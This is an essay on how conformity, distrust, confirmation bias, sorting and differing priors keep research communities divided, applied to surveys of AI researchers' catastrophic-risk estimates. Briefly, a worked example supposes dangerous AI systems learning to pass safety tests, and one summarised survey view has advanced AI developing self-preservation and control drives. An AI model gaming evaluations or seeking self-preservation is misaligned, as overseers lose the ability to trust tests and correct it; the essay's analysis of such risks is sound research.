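People are most candid when their neighbours are evenly divided, because the pressures then cancel. On a star, everyone except the central person has only one neighbour, so all the pressure on them comes from one side. On a circle, each person has two neighbours, so a single dissenter gives both people next to her evenly divided neighbours. A complete network produces the most candour when the whole community is evenly divided, and much less near consensus. The simulations did not include a clumpy network.

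People may not reason as carefully as these Romans. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) describes earlier experiments on networks of seven people. Researchers estimated that only about 10 per cent of a group of Indian villagers, and about half of a group of Mexican university students, drew inferences in a Bayesian way. The others behaved more as if they were averaging their neighbours' opinions. Someone who averages opinions won't give a lone dissenter extra weight, and the convergence proof does not cover people who reason that way.

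### If evidence arrives only once

Conformity looks better when nobody can gather more evidence, as in Zollman's 2010 model, where following the majority pools everyone's private information. He also found that where conformity does harm, some ways of reducing it don't help.

Even when conformity helps in this way, it can leave a community split. Suppose two cliques of eleven are joined by one link, and each hint is right 60 per cent of the time. If each clique adopts the majority view among its own members, it is right about 75 per cent of the time, like the eleven judges in the jury theorem example. But the cliques then end up with opposite answers about 37 per cent of the time. The bridge agents each have ten colleagues and one outside contact, so they stay with their colleagues, and no further evidence arrives to settle the matter. (These figures are a calculation from Zollman's assumptions,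 not a result he reports.)

The result also depends on who conforms. *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity* (Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner, 2014) models people who average their neighbours' stated opinions but shift the opinions they state themselves towards what their neighbours think. This can make the group more accurate. In the model, central people have more influence on the final opinion and conformists have less. Conformity in a well-connected person may therefore help, presumably because it offsets an influence that her evidence doesn't justify. On Weatherall and O'Connor's wheel, by contrast, a conformist at the hub does harm, because the community needs her to pass on what she has learned.

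### If people feel pressure only from their own group

Weatherall and O'Connor use the same network links to determine whose results an agent sees and whom she wants to match. For future work, they suggest using separate links for each, so that scientists learn from everyone but want to conform only to a small in-group.

Fazelpour and Steel simulated something close to this. They divided the ten agents of their complete network, who all see every result, into two social groups. Each agent wanted to match only members of her own group, and the presence of outsiders weakened the pressure to conform. When the groups were the same size, for instance, a unanimous group exerted half the pressure it would have if everyone belonged to it.

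When the preference for conformity was weak, mixed communities did better than uniform ones, and even a single outsider helped. People who privately favoured the better action felt freer to try it, and everyone saw the results. When the preference was strong, the two groups often settled on different actions, and uniform communities did better.

A complete network can stay split in this model but not in Weatherall and O'Connor's, mainly because this model changes whom people want to match. The payoff formula gives the weight on conformity, κ, above which a split can last. Suppose the community is evenly divided and B succeeds one percentage point more often than A. Someone whose whole group does A then stays with it when 0.5κ is greater than 0.01(1 − κ), or κ is above about 0.02. Fazelpour and Steel give the difference in success rates as 0.01 in one footnote and 0.1 in another. With 0.1,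 the threshold would be about 0.17, higher than any value they tested, so they presumably used 0.01.

Fazelpour and Steel drew on experiments with people for the idea that outsiders reduce pressure to conform. In an experiment by Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale, three members of the same fraternity or sorority spent five minutes discussing who had committed a fictional murder before a newcomer joined them. Groups were more likely to name the right culprit when the newcomer came from a different fraternity or sorority, although they felt less confident and thought the discussion had gone less well. Fazelpour and Steel caution that such experiments usually have small samples. This one also measured only the benefit of mixing groups, not whether a lasting split formed.

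#### Public evidence on a clumpy network

We can apply the same idea to the clumpy network. Suppose every result now reaches everyone, but people still feel pressure only from the neighbours they had before. Each of the two cliques has six members. One clique does A, the other does B, and ε is 0.05. The reasoning below is based on the switching rule and is not a published result.

As long as each clique keeps taking its own action, everyone sees many results from both actions. All twelve people's estimates settle near 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B, so they all come to believe that B is better.

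Whether the A clique acts on this depends on k. The bridge agent still has five neighbours doing A and one doing B, so she stays with A when k is above 0.00625, as before. Her colleagues have five neighbours doing A and none doing B, so they stay with A when k is above 0.005. The split in action therefore lasts when k is above 0.00625. Below that value, the bridge agent switches to B and her colleagues follow.

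Making all the evidence public therefore doesn't change the threshold, but it does change why the bridge agent's colleagues stick with A. When evidence travelled only along the links, they believed A was better. When all the evidence is public, they know A is worse and choose it anyway, so the two camps differ only in what they do.

Conformity can keep people's honest beliefs different only if some of the evidence doesn't reach them, and whether this is true of AI researchers is an empirical question. The split is also more fragile when evidence is public. Everyone in the A clique already believes in B, so anyone who acts on belief alone will try it, without the slow first step of teaching the colleagues.

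"Public evidence" has to mean evidence that bears on the choice between the two actions. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates an eighteenth-century dispute over whether burning things release a substance called phlogiston or take up oxygen. Eight agents measured how much gas was absorbed, and eight measured how the weight of the burnt material changed. The two groups told each other what each theory predicted, but the first group still favoured phlogiston and the second favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. The agents had no wish to conform. They disagreed in the first case because the information they exchanged left out what would have settled the question.

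A lasting split may also do less harm than a shared mistake. *Learning Whom to Trust* (2026) describes simulations of 400 agents in two communities, where agents judge whom to believe by how well their decisions turn out. When the communities communicated little with each other, they stayed polarised in all 300 runs. They lost a payoff of about 6,000 by not always choosing the best option, compared with about 12,000 when both communities settled on the wrong option and 450 when both found the right one. The polarised loss is about half the loss when both were wrong, as one would expect if only one community was wrong. These scenarios were picked as illustrations, so they do not show how often each outcome would occur.

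### Small communities and hard problems

Results from network models often hold only for certain parameter values. The Zollman effect, for example, occurs only when the problem is hard and there is little evidence, and Rosenstock and colleagues found no sign of it over most of the range they explored.

Where sparse networks do have an advantage, it can be very small compared with the extra time they take. With B succeeding 50.1 per cent of the time and 1,000 trials per round, a complete network of 100 agents found the better action in 99.12 per cent of runs, and a cycle found it in every run. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

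Rosenstock and colleagues also retested a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which agents sometimes try the action they think is worse to learn about it. If agents explore enough, dense networks do better than sparse ones, which reverses the Zollman effect. This difference also shrinks as the better option becomes easier to recognise. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that since we don't know which settings describe real communities, we should be less confident in an effect that needs special settings. For hard problems, they would rather have people stubborn or curious enough to keep studying an unpopular option than less communication.

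A conformity split depends on k being large enough and on the cliques having few influence links between them. The Zollman effect fades as communities grow, whereas the k needed to maintain a split falls as cliques grow, at least if pressure rises with the number of neighbours. Weatherall and O'Connor warn that many of their results change with the model's settings. The one they call robust is that conformity generally makes a community less successful, and there is less support for the existence of lasting splits than for this result.

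More communication can also do harm for other reasons. In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026), simulated agents passed one another individual pieces of evidence. Groups became less accurate when agents mostly dealt with others like themselves (high homophily) and could also take in a lot of information.

### Simulations on real networks

Most of these networks are invented, but *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses three real ones: 1,000 members of the machine-learning community on Bluesky, 475 X accounts connected with the US Congress, and 37 Hadza hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania.

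The agents guess which of two answers is true, or decline to guess. They start with no fixed rule for forming opinions and learn by trial and error what earns the most reward. A guess earns 0.1 if it is right and loses 0.2 if it is wrong, and the same amounts apply to matching or clashing with neighbours. Each agent gets at most one private clue, and on the two social media networks most get none.

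Strong conformity made the two online networks much less accurate, and many agents publicly gave the opposite answer to the one they privately believed. The Congress network, which has distinct clusters, was more prone to polarised states. In one run, most agents in one cluster gave the wrong answer although they privately had the right one, the same pattern as a clique that keeps doing A while knowing that B is better. On the small Hadza network, some conformity helped because it led unsure agents to guess instead of staying silent.

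The simulated agents most resembled the Bluesky users when agreement made up 80 per cent of the reward. This is the closest any of these simulations comes to AI researchers, but it is weak evidence about how much researchers conform. Seier and colleagues compared how the agents distributed their attention with how real users distributed their likes. They did not compare anyone's opinions, and simple rules of thumb predicted the likes about as well as the model did. The model also failed to reproduce the attention patterns in the Congress data, which Seier and colleagues attribute to political incentives that it leaves out. Each run lasted only 20 steps, too few to show that a split is permanent.

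### What laboratory experiments have tested

Agranov and colleagues placed people in networks of 18, several of which contained large cliques. A computer chose white or blue, and each person got a private signal that was right 70 per cent of the time. Everyone then guessed the colour repeatedly, seeing their neighbours' earlier guesses each time, until nobody had changed their guess for three rounds.

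Over 92 per cent of first guesses matched the private signal. People then changed their minds too little. Those who disagreed with most of their neighbours tended to keep their first guess, and people often failed to copy a neighbour who clearly knew more than they did. Networks with one or two large cliques did as well as the complete network when most signals were right, but they often failed when the signals were nearly balanced.

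In one of the networks, nine people formed a clique, and one of them, the gatekeeper, was the only contact of the nine people outside it. When the gatekeeper got no private signal, and everyone knew this, people copied her more, and the group avoided more than 70 per cent of the errors it had made when the gatekeeper's signal had put her in the minority. The likely reason is that people no longer suspected her of clinging to her own signal.

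The subjects earned money only for correct guesses, so the experiment shows how people learn from one another when they aren't rewarded for fitting in. In that setting they copied one another too little, which can keep groups in disagreement just as conformity can. Disagreement between two groups of researchers is therefore not enough to show that they are conforming, since stubbornness could also explain it.

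Other experiments are relevant to parts of the model. Rosenstock and colleagues cite two that found some evidence for an effect like Zollman's. In one, Mason, Jones and Goldstone had people search for the options with the highest payoffs, and less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult. Weatherall and O'Connor cite an experiment by Berger and colleagues in which people went along with others more often when they shared a social identity with them. Weatherall and O'Connor think a preference for conformity may explain this better than careful inference does. That explanation would fit the idea that people feel pressure to conform mainly from their own group.

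None of these experiments tested whether a wish to conform can keep two groups in disagreement while evidence passes between them. A test would have to reward people for matching their neighbours as well as for being right, let them see one another's results, and compare a clumpy network with a cycle. If the model is right, disagreement should last on the clumpy network and disappear on the cycle.

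## Other mechanisms that produce lasting disagreement

A community can stay divided even if nobody minds standing out. People may choose to work elsewhere or distrust those who disagree with them. They may also dismiss surprising results, or start from such different assumptions that they interpret the same result differently. *Belief polarization in agents with Bayesian Belief Networks* distinguishes between disagreement that arises from relations between people and disagreement that arises from relations among one person's beliefs.

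### Distrust

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) starts with a dispute over Lyme disease, a tick-borne bacterial infection. Some physicians believe the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics, so they prescribe long courses. Most think the remaining symptoms come from earlier damage or other illnesses, and cite randomised trials in which long courses did not help. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but the majority regards the physicians who prescribe long courses as quacks, and those physicians suspect the majority of serving industry.

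The model is a simpler version of the bandit problem. Every agent knows that action A succeeds half the time and that B succeeds either slightly more or slightly less often. An agent's credence is her probability that B is better. If it is above one half, she tries B. Otherwise she tries A and learns nothing from the result because she already knows A's success rate. The network is complete, so everyone sees every result.

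Agents treat other people's results as uncertain, however. Suppose a colleague reports a result E, such as seven successes in ten trials of B. Let d be the difference between his credence and the listener's, m the strength of distrust, and P(E) the probability she gave to that result before he reported it. Her probability that it really happened is now:

P′(E) = 1 − min(1, d·m) · (1 − P(E))

If they agree exactly, d is zero and she fully accepts his report. If d·m is 1 or more, P′(E) equals P(E), so his report doesn't change her belief about E.

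She then updates her credence in H, the hypothesis that B is better, by a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence:

P′(H) = P(H | E) · P′(E) + P(H | not E) · (1 − P′(E))

This is an average of what she would believe if the result were real and what she would believe if it were not, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Substituting the first formula into the second gives a simpler one, which holds while d·m is below 1:

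P′(H) = (1 − d·m) · P(H | E) + d·m · P(H)

So she moves only part of the way from her old credence to the one she would have with full trust, and she moves less the more she disagrees with her colleague.

Suppose m = 2, and B succeeds 60 per cent of the time if it is better and 40 per cent if it is worse. An optimist's credence that B is better is 0.6, and a sceptic's is 0.3. The optimist gets seven successes in ten trials, and his credence rises to 0.88. If the sceptic fully trusted his result, her credence would rise to 0.68 and she would start trying B. But d·m is 0.6, so she moves only 40 per cent of the way, to 0.45. The gap has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so she will discount his next result more heavily.

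O'Connor and Weatherall use this pair to show how a gap in trust can develop. Under the formula, these two could still end up agreeing, because a second run of seven successes would lift the sceptic just above one half. If she had started at 0.2, the first result would have taken her only to 0.27. The gap between their beliefs would then be 0.61 and d·m would be above 1, so she would ignore whatever he reported next.

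A split of this kind can last even when everyone is linked to everyone else, because the sceptic never tries B herself and doesn't believe the people who do. Once the optimists are nearly certain, she ignores them if her credence is below 1 − 1/m, which is one half when m = 2 and about 0.09 when m = 1.1. When m is 1 or less, everyone keeps some influence on everyone else, and the community eventually agrees. At m = 1, agreement took two or three times as long, on average, as with full trust. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) likewise found, in variations on this model, that discounting neighbours' evidence delays convergence to the truth.

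Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the runs ended in a split, 40 per cent in agreement on B and 10 per cent in agreement on A. These shares depend on which settings they chose, and they counted a run with even one permanent holdout as a split. Large communities split slightly more often because they were more likely to contain at least one holdout. In a harsher version of the model, agents treat results from agents they strongly distrust as evidence for the opposite conclusion, and the sceptics become almost certain that B is worse.

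#### The objection about order

The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg objects that these agents' conclusions depend on the order in which they hear the evidence. Normally, two people who start with the same opinion and hear the same reports in different orders should still end up agreeing.

The order in which the sceptic, whose credence is 0.3, hears her colleagues' reports can determine whether she tries B. Suppose a moderate with a credence of 0.6 and an enthusiast with a credence of 0.85 each report seven successes in ten trials. If she hears the moderate first, her credence rises to 0.45, which is close enough to the enthusiast's for her to give his report some weight. She ends at 0.53 and starts trying B. If she hears the enthusiast first, the gap between their credences is 0.55 and she ignores him. The moderate's report then raises her credence to 0.45, and she stays with A.

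Milder distrust would not remove the problem. Each report changes the listener's credence. This changes how far her credence is from the next person's, and therefore how much weight she gives his report.

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, study a related case, in which someone merges her probability for a claim with another person's and then adjusts her other beliefs by Jeffrey's rule. They prove that, under four conditions, multiplying the odds is the only way of merging that always makes the order in which she consults people irrelevant. For example, 40 per cent (odds of 2 to 3) and 80 per cent (odds of 4 to 1) merge to odds of 8 to 3, or about 73 per cent, whereas averaging would give 60 per cent. One condition is that swapping the two people's opinions makes no difference, which suits people who regard each other as equally competent. Agents who distrust each other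 do not, so the theorem cannot readily be used to repair the distrust model.

Weisberg argues in *Commutativity or Holism?* that Jeffrey's rule cannot satisfy two widely held demands at once: that the order of our experiences should not matter, and that what an experience supports should always depend on our background assumptions.

O'Connor and Weatherall had already conceded part of this point, saying they might not want to call their agents' habit rational "with a capital 'R'". They still defend it as reasonable, because someone who believes many strange things is probably a poor source. Weatherall (2025) presents the same rule in the lecture slides *Polarization and Factionalization* and does not discuss the order of evidence. Weatherall does recommend a better kind of distrust, which is to discount sources whose results are consistently statistical outliers.

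Weisberg's objection counts against the idea that perfectly rational scientists would split in this way, but less against the model as a description of people, who may well let the order of evidence influence them.

### Linked beliefs

People who disagree about one question often disagree about others that seem unrelated. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, extended the distrust model to explain this. Agents now face two separate bandit problems, and they judge a colleague by his views on both. If one agent's credences are p₁ and p₂ and the other's are q₁ and q₂, the distance between them is:

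d = √((p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)²)

Suppose two researchers differ by 0.2 on the first question and 0.6 on the second, which puts them about 0.63 apart overall. With m = 2, people ignore anyone more than 0.5 away, so these two ignore each other's results on both questions. If they had judged each other on the first question alone, they would have given each other's results on it 60 per cent of full weight.

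Adding a question makes splits more likely, because it gives people another way to be far apart. The greatest possible distance rises to √2 (about 1.41), so permanent splits become possible once m exceeds 1/√2 (about 0.71) instead of 1.

People's answers to the two questions line up because they end up listening to the same colleagues on both. In the simplest simulations, half the agents began certain that B was better on the first question, and half began certain that it was worse. When the community then took up a second question, any split tended to follow the existing divide, though chance determined which camp ended up with which answer. When agents formed both opinions from scratch, the opinions still matched more closely than in simulations where agents judged each question separately. Very strong distrust weakened the match, because communities could then break into four camps, one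 for each combination of answers.

These results assume that distance adds up across questions. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that people might instead trust anyone who agrees with them on at least one question. In that case, extra questions could only bring people closer together.

This mechanism might explain a correlation between researchers' p(doom) and their opinions on an unrelated technical dispute. It is less useful when the opinions are logically connected. Someone who expects very powerful AI soon has a reason to worry about it more, so distrust isn't needed to explain a correlation between those two beliefs.

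### Confirmation bias

People with confirmation bias tend to reject a result that doesn't fit what they already believe, whereas distrustful agents judge a result by who produced it. The philosophers Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor added confirmation bias to the version of the bandit model with beta distributions.

Each agent works out λ, the probability she would have given a colleague's result before seeing it. She accepts the result with probability λ^t, where t is the strength of her bias. At t = 0 she accepts every result. If λ is 0.05, she accepts the result 22 per cent of the time at t = 0.5 and 5 per cent at t = 1. She always accepts her own results.

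Agents with firmer beliefs reject more of the results their colleagues report. If a colleague reports ten successes in ten trials, an agent whose belief about that action is (α, β) = (2, 2) gives that result a probability of about 4 per cent. An agent with (50, 50) expects the same success rate but gives the result a probability of only about 0.15 per cent. At t = 0.5, the first agent accepts the result about 20 per cent of the time and the second about 4 per cent.

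Groups with this bias agreed on the better action more often than groups without it. As in the Zollman effect, they kept testing both actions for longer. The benefit was small on easy problems, and agreement took longer, sometimes much longer.

These groups always agreed in the end, because every result had some chance of being accepted. Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a stricter rule, under which agents discard any result whose λ falls below a fixed threshold. Some groups then split permanently, because each side found the other's results too improbable to accept. Splits became more common as the threshold rose, and at high thresholds fewer agents reached correct beliefs.

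In both the strict version and the distrust model, a permanent split requires people to ignore some evidence completely. If they only give it too little weight, the split is temporary, although it could outlast a research career.

### Sorting

Groups can also differ because people choose where to work. Suppose 50 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 40 per cent, another 50 put it at 5 per cent, and two employers have 50 posts each. If 40 of the worried researchers join the first employer and 10 join the second, the average estimate is 33 per cent at the first and 12 per cent at the second. A survey would find very different views at the two employers, although nobody has changed their mind or felt pressure to.

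Sorting in this pure form explains why opinions cluster but not why they differed in the first place. It also does not stop people from learning from published evidence. Sorting can make a disagreement last only if it affects whom people learn from.

Bolletta and Pin (2024), in *Dynamic opinion updating with endogenous networks*, model people who repeatedly choose their friends and then move towards their friends' opinions. Opinions start between 0 and 1. Each friend brings a fixed benefit V, but people dislike both disagreeing with friends and changing their own opinion. The parameter f, between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on agreeing with friends. By their formula, someone who expects to have only one friend, at a distance D in opinion, expects that friendship to be worth:

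V − f(1 − f)D²

This is positive only if D is below √(V/(f(1 − f))). With V = 0.04 and f = 0.5, the limit is 0.4. Bolletta and Pin prove that if the gap between two neighbors in the ranking of opinions ever exceeds this limit, the network splits there for good. Each group then settles on its own opinion, unless it splits again.

A small difference in V can decide whether a community splits permanently or reaches consensus. In one simulation with 101 people and f = 0.5, the community split permanently when V was 0.0350916. When V was 0.0350917, it reached consensus after a period in which opinions looked polarised.

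The model shows that people's choice of company can make a gap in opinion permanent. It does not isolate the effect of sorting, because its people also adjust their opinions to fit in with their friends. It is also about questions with no true answer, such as moral ones, and nobody in it gathers evidence.

Sorting can also create the conditions for conformity. If people join organisations whose views they share and make most of their contacts there, their network becomes clumpy. Sorting may even remove the bridge agent, since someone who comes to agree with the other group can move to it.

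### Different starting assumptions

People who trust one another completely, and who accept every result, can still disagree for a long time if they start far apart. Bayes' rule is easiest to see in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 60 per cent. Both then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning that the evidence is three times as probable if a catastrophe will happen as if it won't. The first moves to about 3 per cent and the second to about 82 per cent. They have responded identically to the evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 59 to 79 percentage points.

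A disagreement of this kind fades if strong evidence keeps coming. The first researcher would need five independent pieces of evidence like this one to pass 50 per cent, and after ten she would be above 99 per cent. But informative evidence about AI catastrophe is scarce, so disagreement about it could last a long time.

The problem is harder if people also disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose a new AI system passes a safety test, and two researchers both thought at first that it was 50 per cent likely to be dangerous. They agree that 90 per cent of safe systems and 10 per cent of dangerous ones pass if the test is sound, and that 30 per cent of safe systems and 70 per cent of dangerous ones pass if it is compromised because dangerous systems have learned to look good on it.

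The first researcher is 90 per cent confident that the test is sound. For her, the probability of a pass is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84 if the system is safe and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16 if it is dangerous. Her credence that it is dangerous falls to 16 per cent. The second researcher is only 20 per cent confident in the test. His two probabilities are 0.42 and 0.58, so his credence that the system is dangerous rises to 58 per cent. (All these numbers are invented for illustration.)

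Both researchers have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence, and their beliefs have moved further apart. News that more systems have passed the test is unlikely to bring them closer to agreement. They need evidence about the test itself, such as its results on systems already known to be dangerous.

### How to tell the mechanisms apart

The table below gives the predictions for each mechanism acting alone. Most are inferences from the models rather than published results. "Well-connected" people have contacts in the other camp, and "anonymity" means hiding who is answering a question. Hiding who produced a piece of evidence is a different measure, which should help with distrust but not with confirmation bias.

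In Weatherall and O'Connor's conformity model, when a network consists of tightly connected groups with few links between them, only the agent linking the groups holds a view that differs from the one it expresses. A survey could therefore find that anonymity changes very few answers even if conformity sustains the disagreement between groups. Private answers from people with contacts in both groups would be the most informative.

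Several of these mechanisms may operate together in real communities. A researcher might choose a like-minded employer, learn to distrust outsiders while working there, and later keep quiet about her doubts.

| Mechanism | Do private and public views differ? | Do well-connected people differ from their group? | Does anonymity change answers? | Does sharing evidence close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
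| Conformity | Yes, for people who have seen the other side's evidence | In private, but not in public | Yes, for those same people | In belief, if it reaches everyone; in action, only if pressure is weak |
| Distrust | No | Only if their opinions are close enough for them to trust the other side | No | Not between people who are far apart, unless it comes from someone both trust |
| Linked beliefs | No | Only if they are also close on the other questions | No | As for distrust, but disagreement on other questions also gets in the way |
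| Confirmation bias | No | Somewhat, if the bias is moderate, because they see more of the other side's results | No | Slowly if the bias is moderate; not if it is strong |
| Sorting | No | Often, because people with mixed views choose mixed company | No | Yes, if people on both sides read it and interpret it alike |
| Different starting assumptions | No | No | No | Slowly if only the priors differ; not if people disagree about what the evidence means |

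## What AI researchers say about catastrophic risk

These mechanisms all explain why groups continue to disagree, so they are relevant only if AI researchers form groups with different views. Surveys clearly show that researchers disagree widely. It is much harder to tell whether their views fall into separate camps or along a continuum, and whether they are converging.

### Public estimates

Individuals' published estimates of the risk cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers the risk effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent.

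In the autumn of 2026, several safety researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent.

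In September, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI systems from human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. The second statement sounds more alarmed, but he gave no probability in either, so we can't tell whether his estimate rose.

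These people are answering different questions. Hubinger's figure covers ten years and Christiano's statement covers three, and a takeover might leave people alive. Different time horizons alone can make people who agree appear to disagree. Suppose two researchers both think the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent in each decade if none has happened yet. If one reports the risk for the next ten years and the other for the next fifty, they will say 10 and 41 per cent.

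Time horizons also change when other people repeat the numbers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates it as "by 2030". Shendruk's main complaint is that no data support such figures. That is a good reason not to treat them as measurements of the risk, but they still show what the people who gave them believe.

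### Surveys that ask for a probability

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, questioning authors at leading AI conferences in four rounds since 2016. In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. One question was about the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. AI Impacts reports that, across four related questions, between a third and a half of participants gave 10 per cent or more.

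Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59 per cent put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 5 per cent or more.

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median probability of 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome, the same as in 2016. The median was 5 per cent again in 2023. Another survey got 2 per cent on a similar question. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the page for the 2024 round, sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

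Opinions may have changed even though the median has been steady. The median would stay at 5 per cent even if everyone above it moved to 50 per cent and everyone below it moved to 0.1 per cent. But the disagreement is not new. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts because some people were already worried about superintelligent AI while others dismissed it as science fiction.

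### A survey that asks what worries people most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London think it is a mistake to ask researchers for probabilities, because this treats them as forecasters and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. For their paper *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they wrote in the summer of 2024 to about 99,500 people who had published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand.

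Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and jobs (7 per cent). Only 3 per cent named existential risk. In answer to another question, 87 per cent said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

The UCL and AI Impacts results are compatible, though they look very different. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Many of the AI Impacts optimists expected AI to do more good than harm and still gave disaster a 5 per cent chance.

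The 3 per cent also depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted worries about alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent) separately from existential risk (3.4 per cent before rounding). If no answer fell into more than one of these four categories, together they make up 10.4 per cent, which is still a small minority but about three times the share for existential risk alone.

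### What wording can do

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Someone who thinks such machines have a 25 per cent chance of ever existing, and a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if they do, would have to answer "20 per cent" even though she puts the overall risk from them at 5 per cent.

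AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, published in 2025, answers part of this criticism. None of the survey's three versions of the extinction question includes that assumption, and their median answers were 5, 10 and 5 per cent. Half the respondents also answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before any about extinction. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully. AI Impacts agrees that the respondents' forecasts are unreliable and often inconsistent, but argues that it is still worth knowing whether researchers are worried.

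Of the three versions, the one about catastrophe caused by "human inability to control" AI had a median of 10 per cent, while the one about catastrophe from AI in general had a median of 5 per cent. Inability to control AI is only one way it could cause a catastrophe, so the first probability cannot be higher than the second. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording.

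The format of the answer can matter far more. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, one group saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than other participants'. AI Impacts points out that only one study has found such a large effect, and doubts that many of its own respondents wrote 5 per cent when they meant a tiny probability.

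Fixed answer categories can hide or exaggerate differences between respondents. A category running from 0 to 20 per cent groups someone who thinks the risk is one in a million with someone who thinks it is one in six. When respondents can give any number, they tend to choose round ones, so a chart of their answers may have peaks at 5, 10 and 50 per cent that do not correspond to any camps.

### Who answers

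*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much estimates can depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, about three times that of the researchers. Changes to the wording and two more years of AI progress may account for some of the gap, but people who attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most.

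Most researchers who receive a survey don't answer it. About 15 per cent of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent for their own survey, whereas AI Impacts puts the rate for that survey at 4 per cent. Both are correct, because 7.6 per cent of the people invited started the questionnaire and 4.3 per cent were included in the analysis.

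A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many unconcerned researchers had never opened the survey. AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. It also found that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of the risk of 5 per cent, the same as the overall median, so safety enthusiasts cannot have produced that result.

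This is a convincing defence of the median, but it is less reassuring about the extremes, which matter most when looking for camps. If firm sceptics refuse to take part, as Dietterich did, a survey could show one broad group in a field that contains two.

### Field's two worldviews

Severin Field's survey comes closest to measuring whether AI researchers fall into camps. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the invitations went to people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, about 100 went to doctoral students, and about 20 to LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

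Participants rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, then read one of four short texts about AI and rated the statements again. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, and asked participants when they thought we should build it.

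Field concludes that experts cluster into two viewpoints:

- **AI as a controllable tool.** Future AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. People with these beliefs tended to want AGI sooner.
- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** Sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. People with these beliefs tended to know more about AI safety and to be more cautious about building AGI.

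Field grouped the statements rather than the researchers. Someone who agrees with one "tool" statement is likely to agree with the others, but this would also be true if researchers were spread evenly from very relaxed to very worried. The correlation therefore doesn't show that researchers fall into two separate groups.

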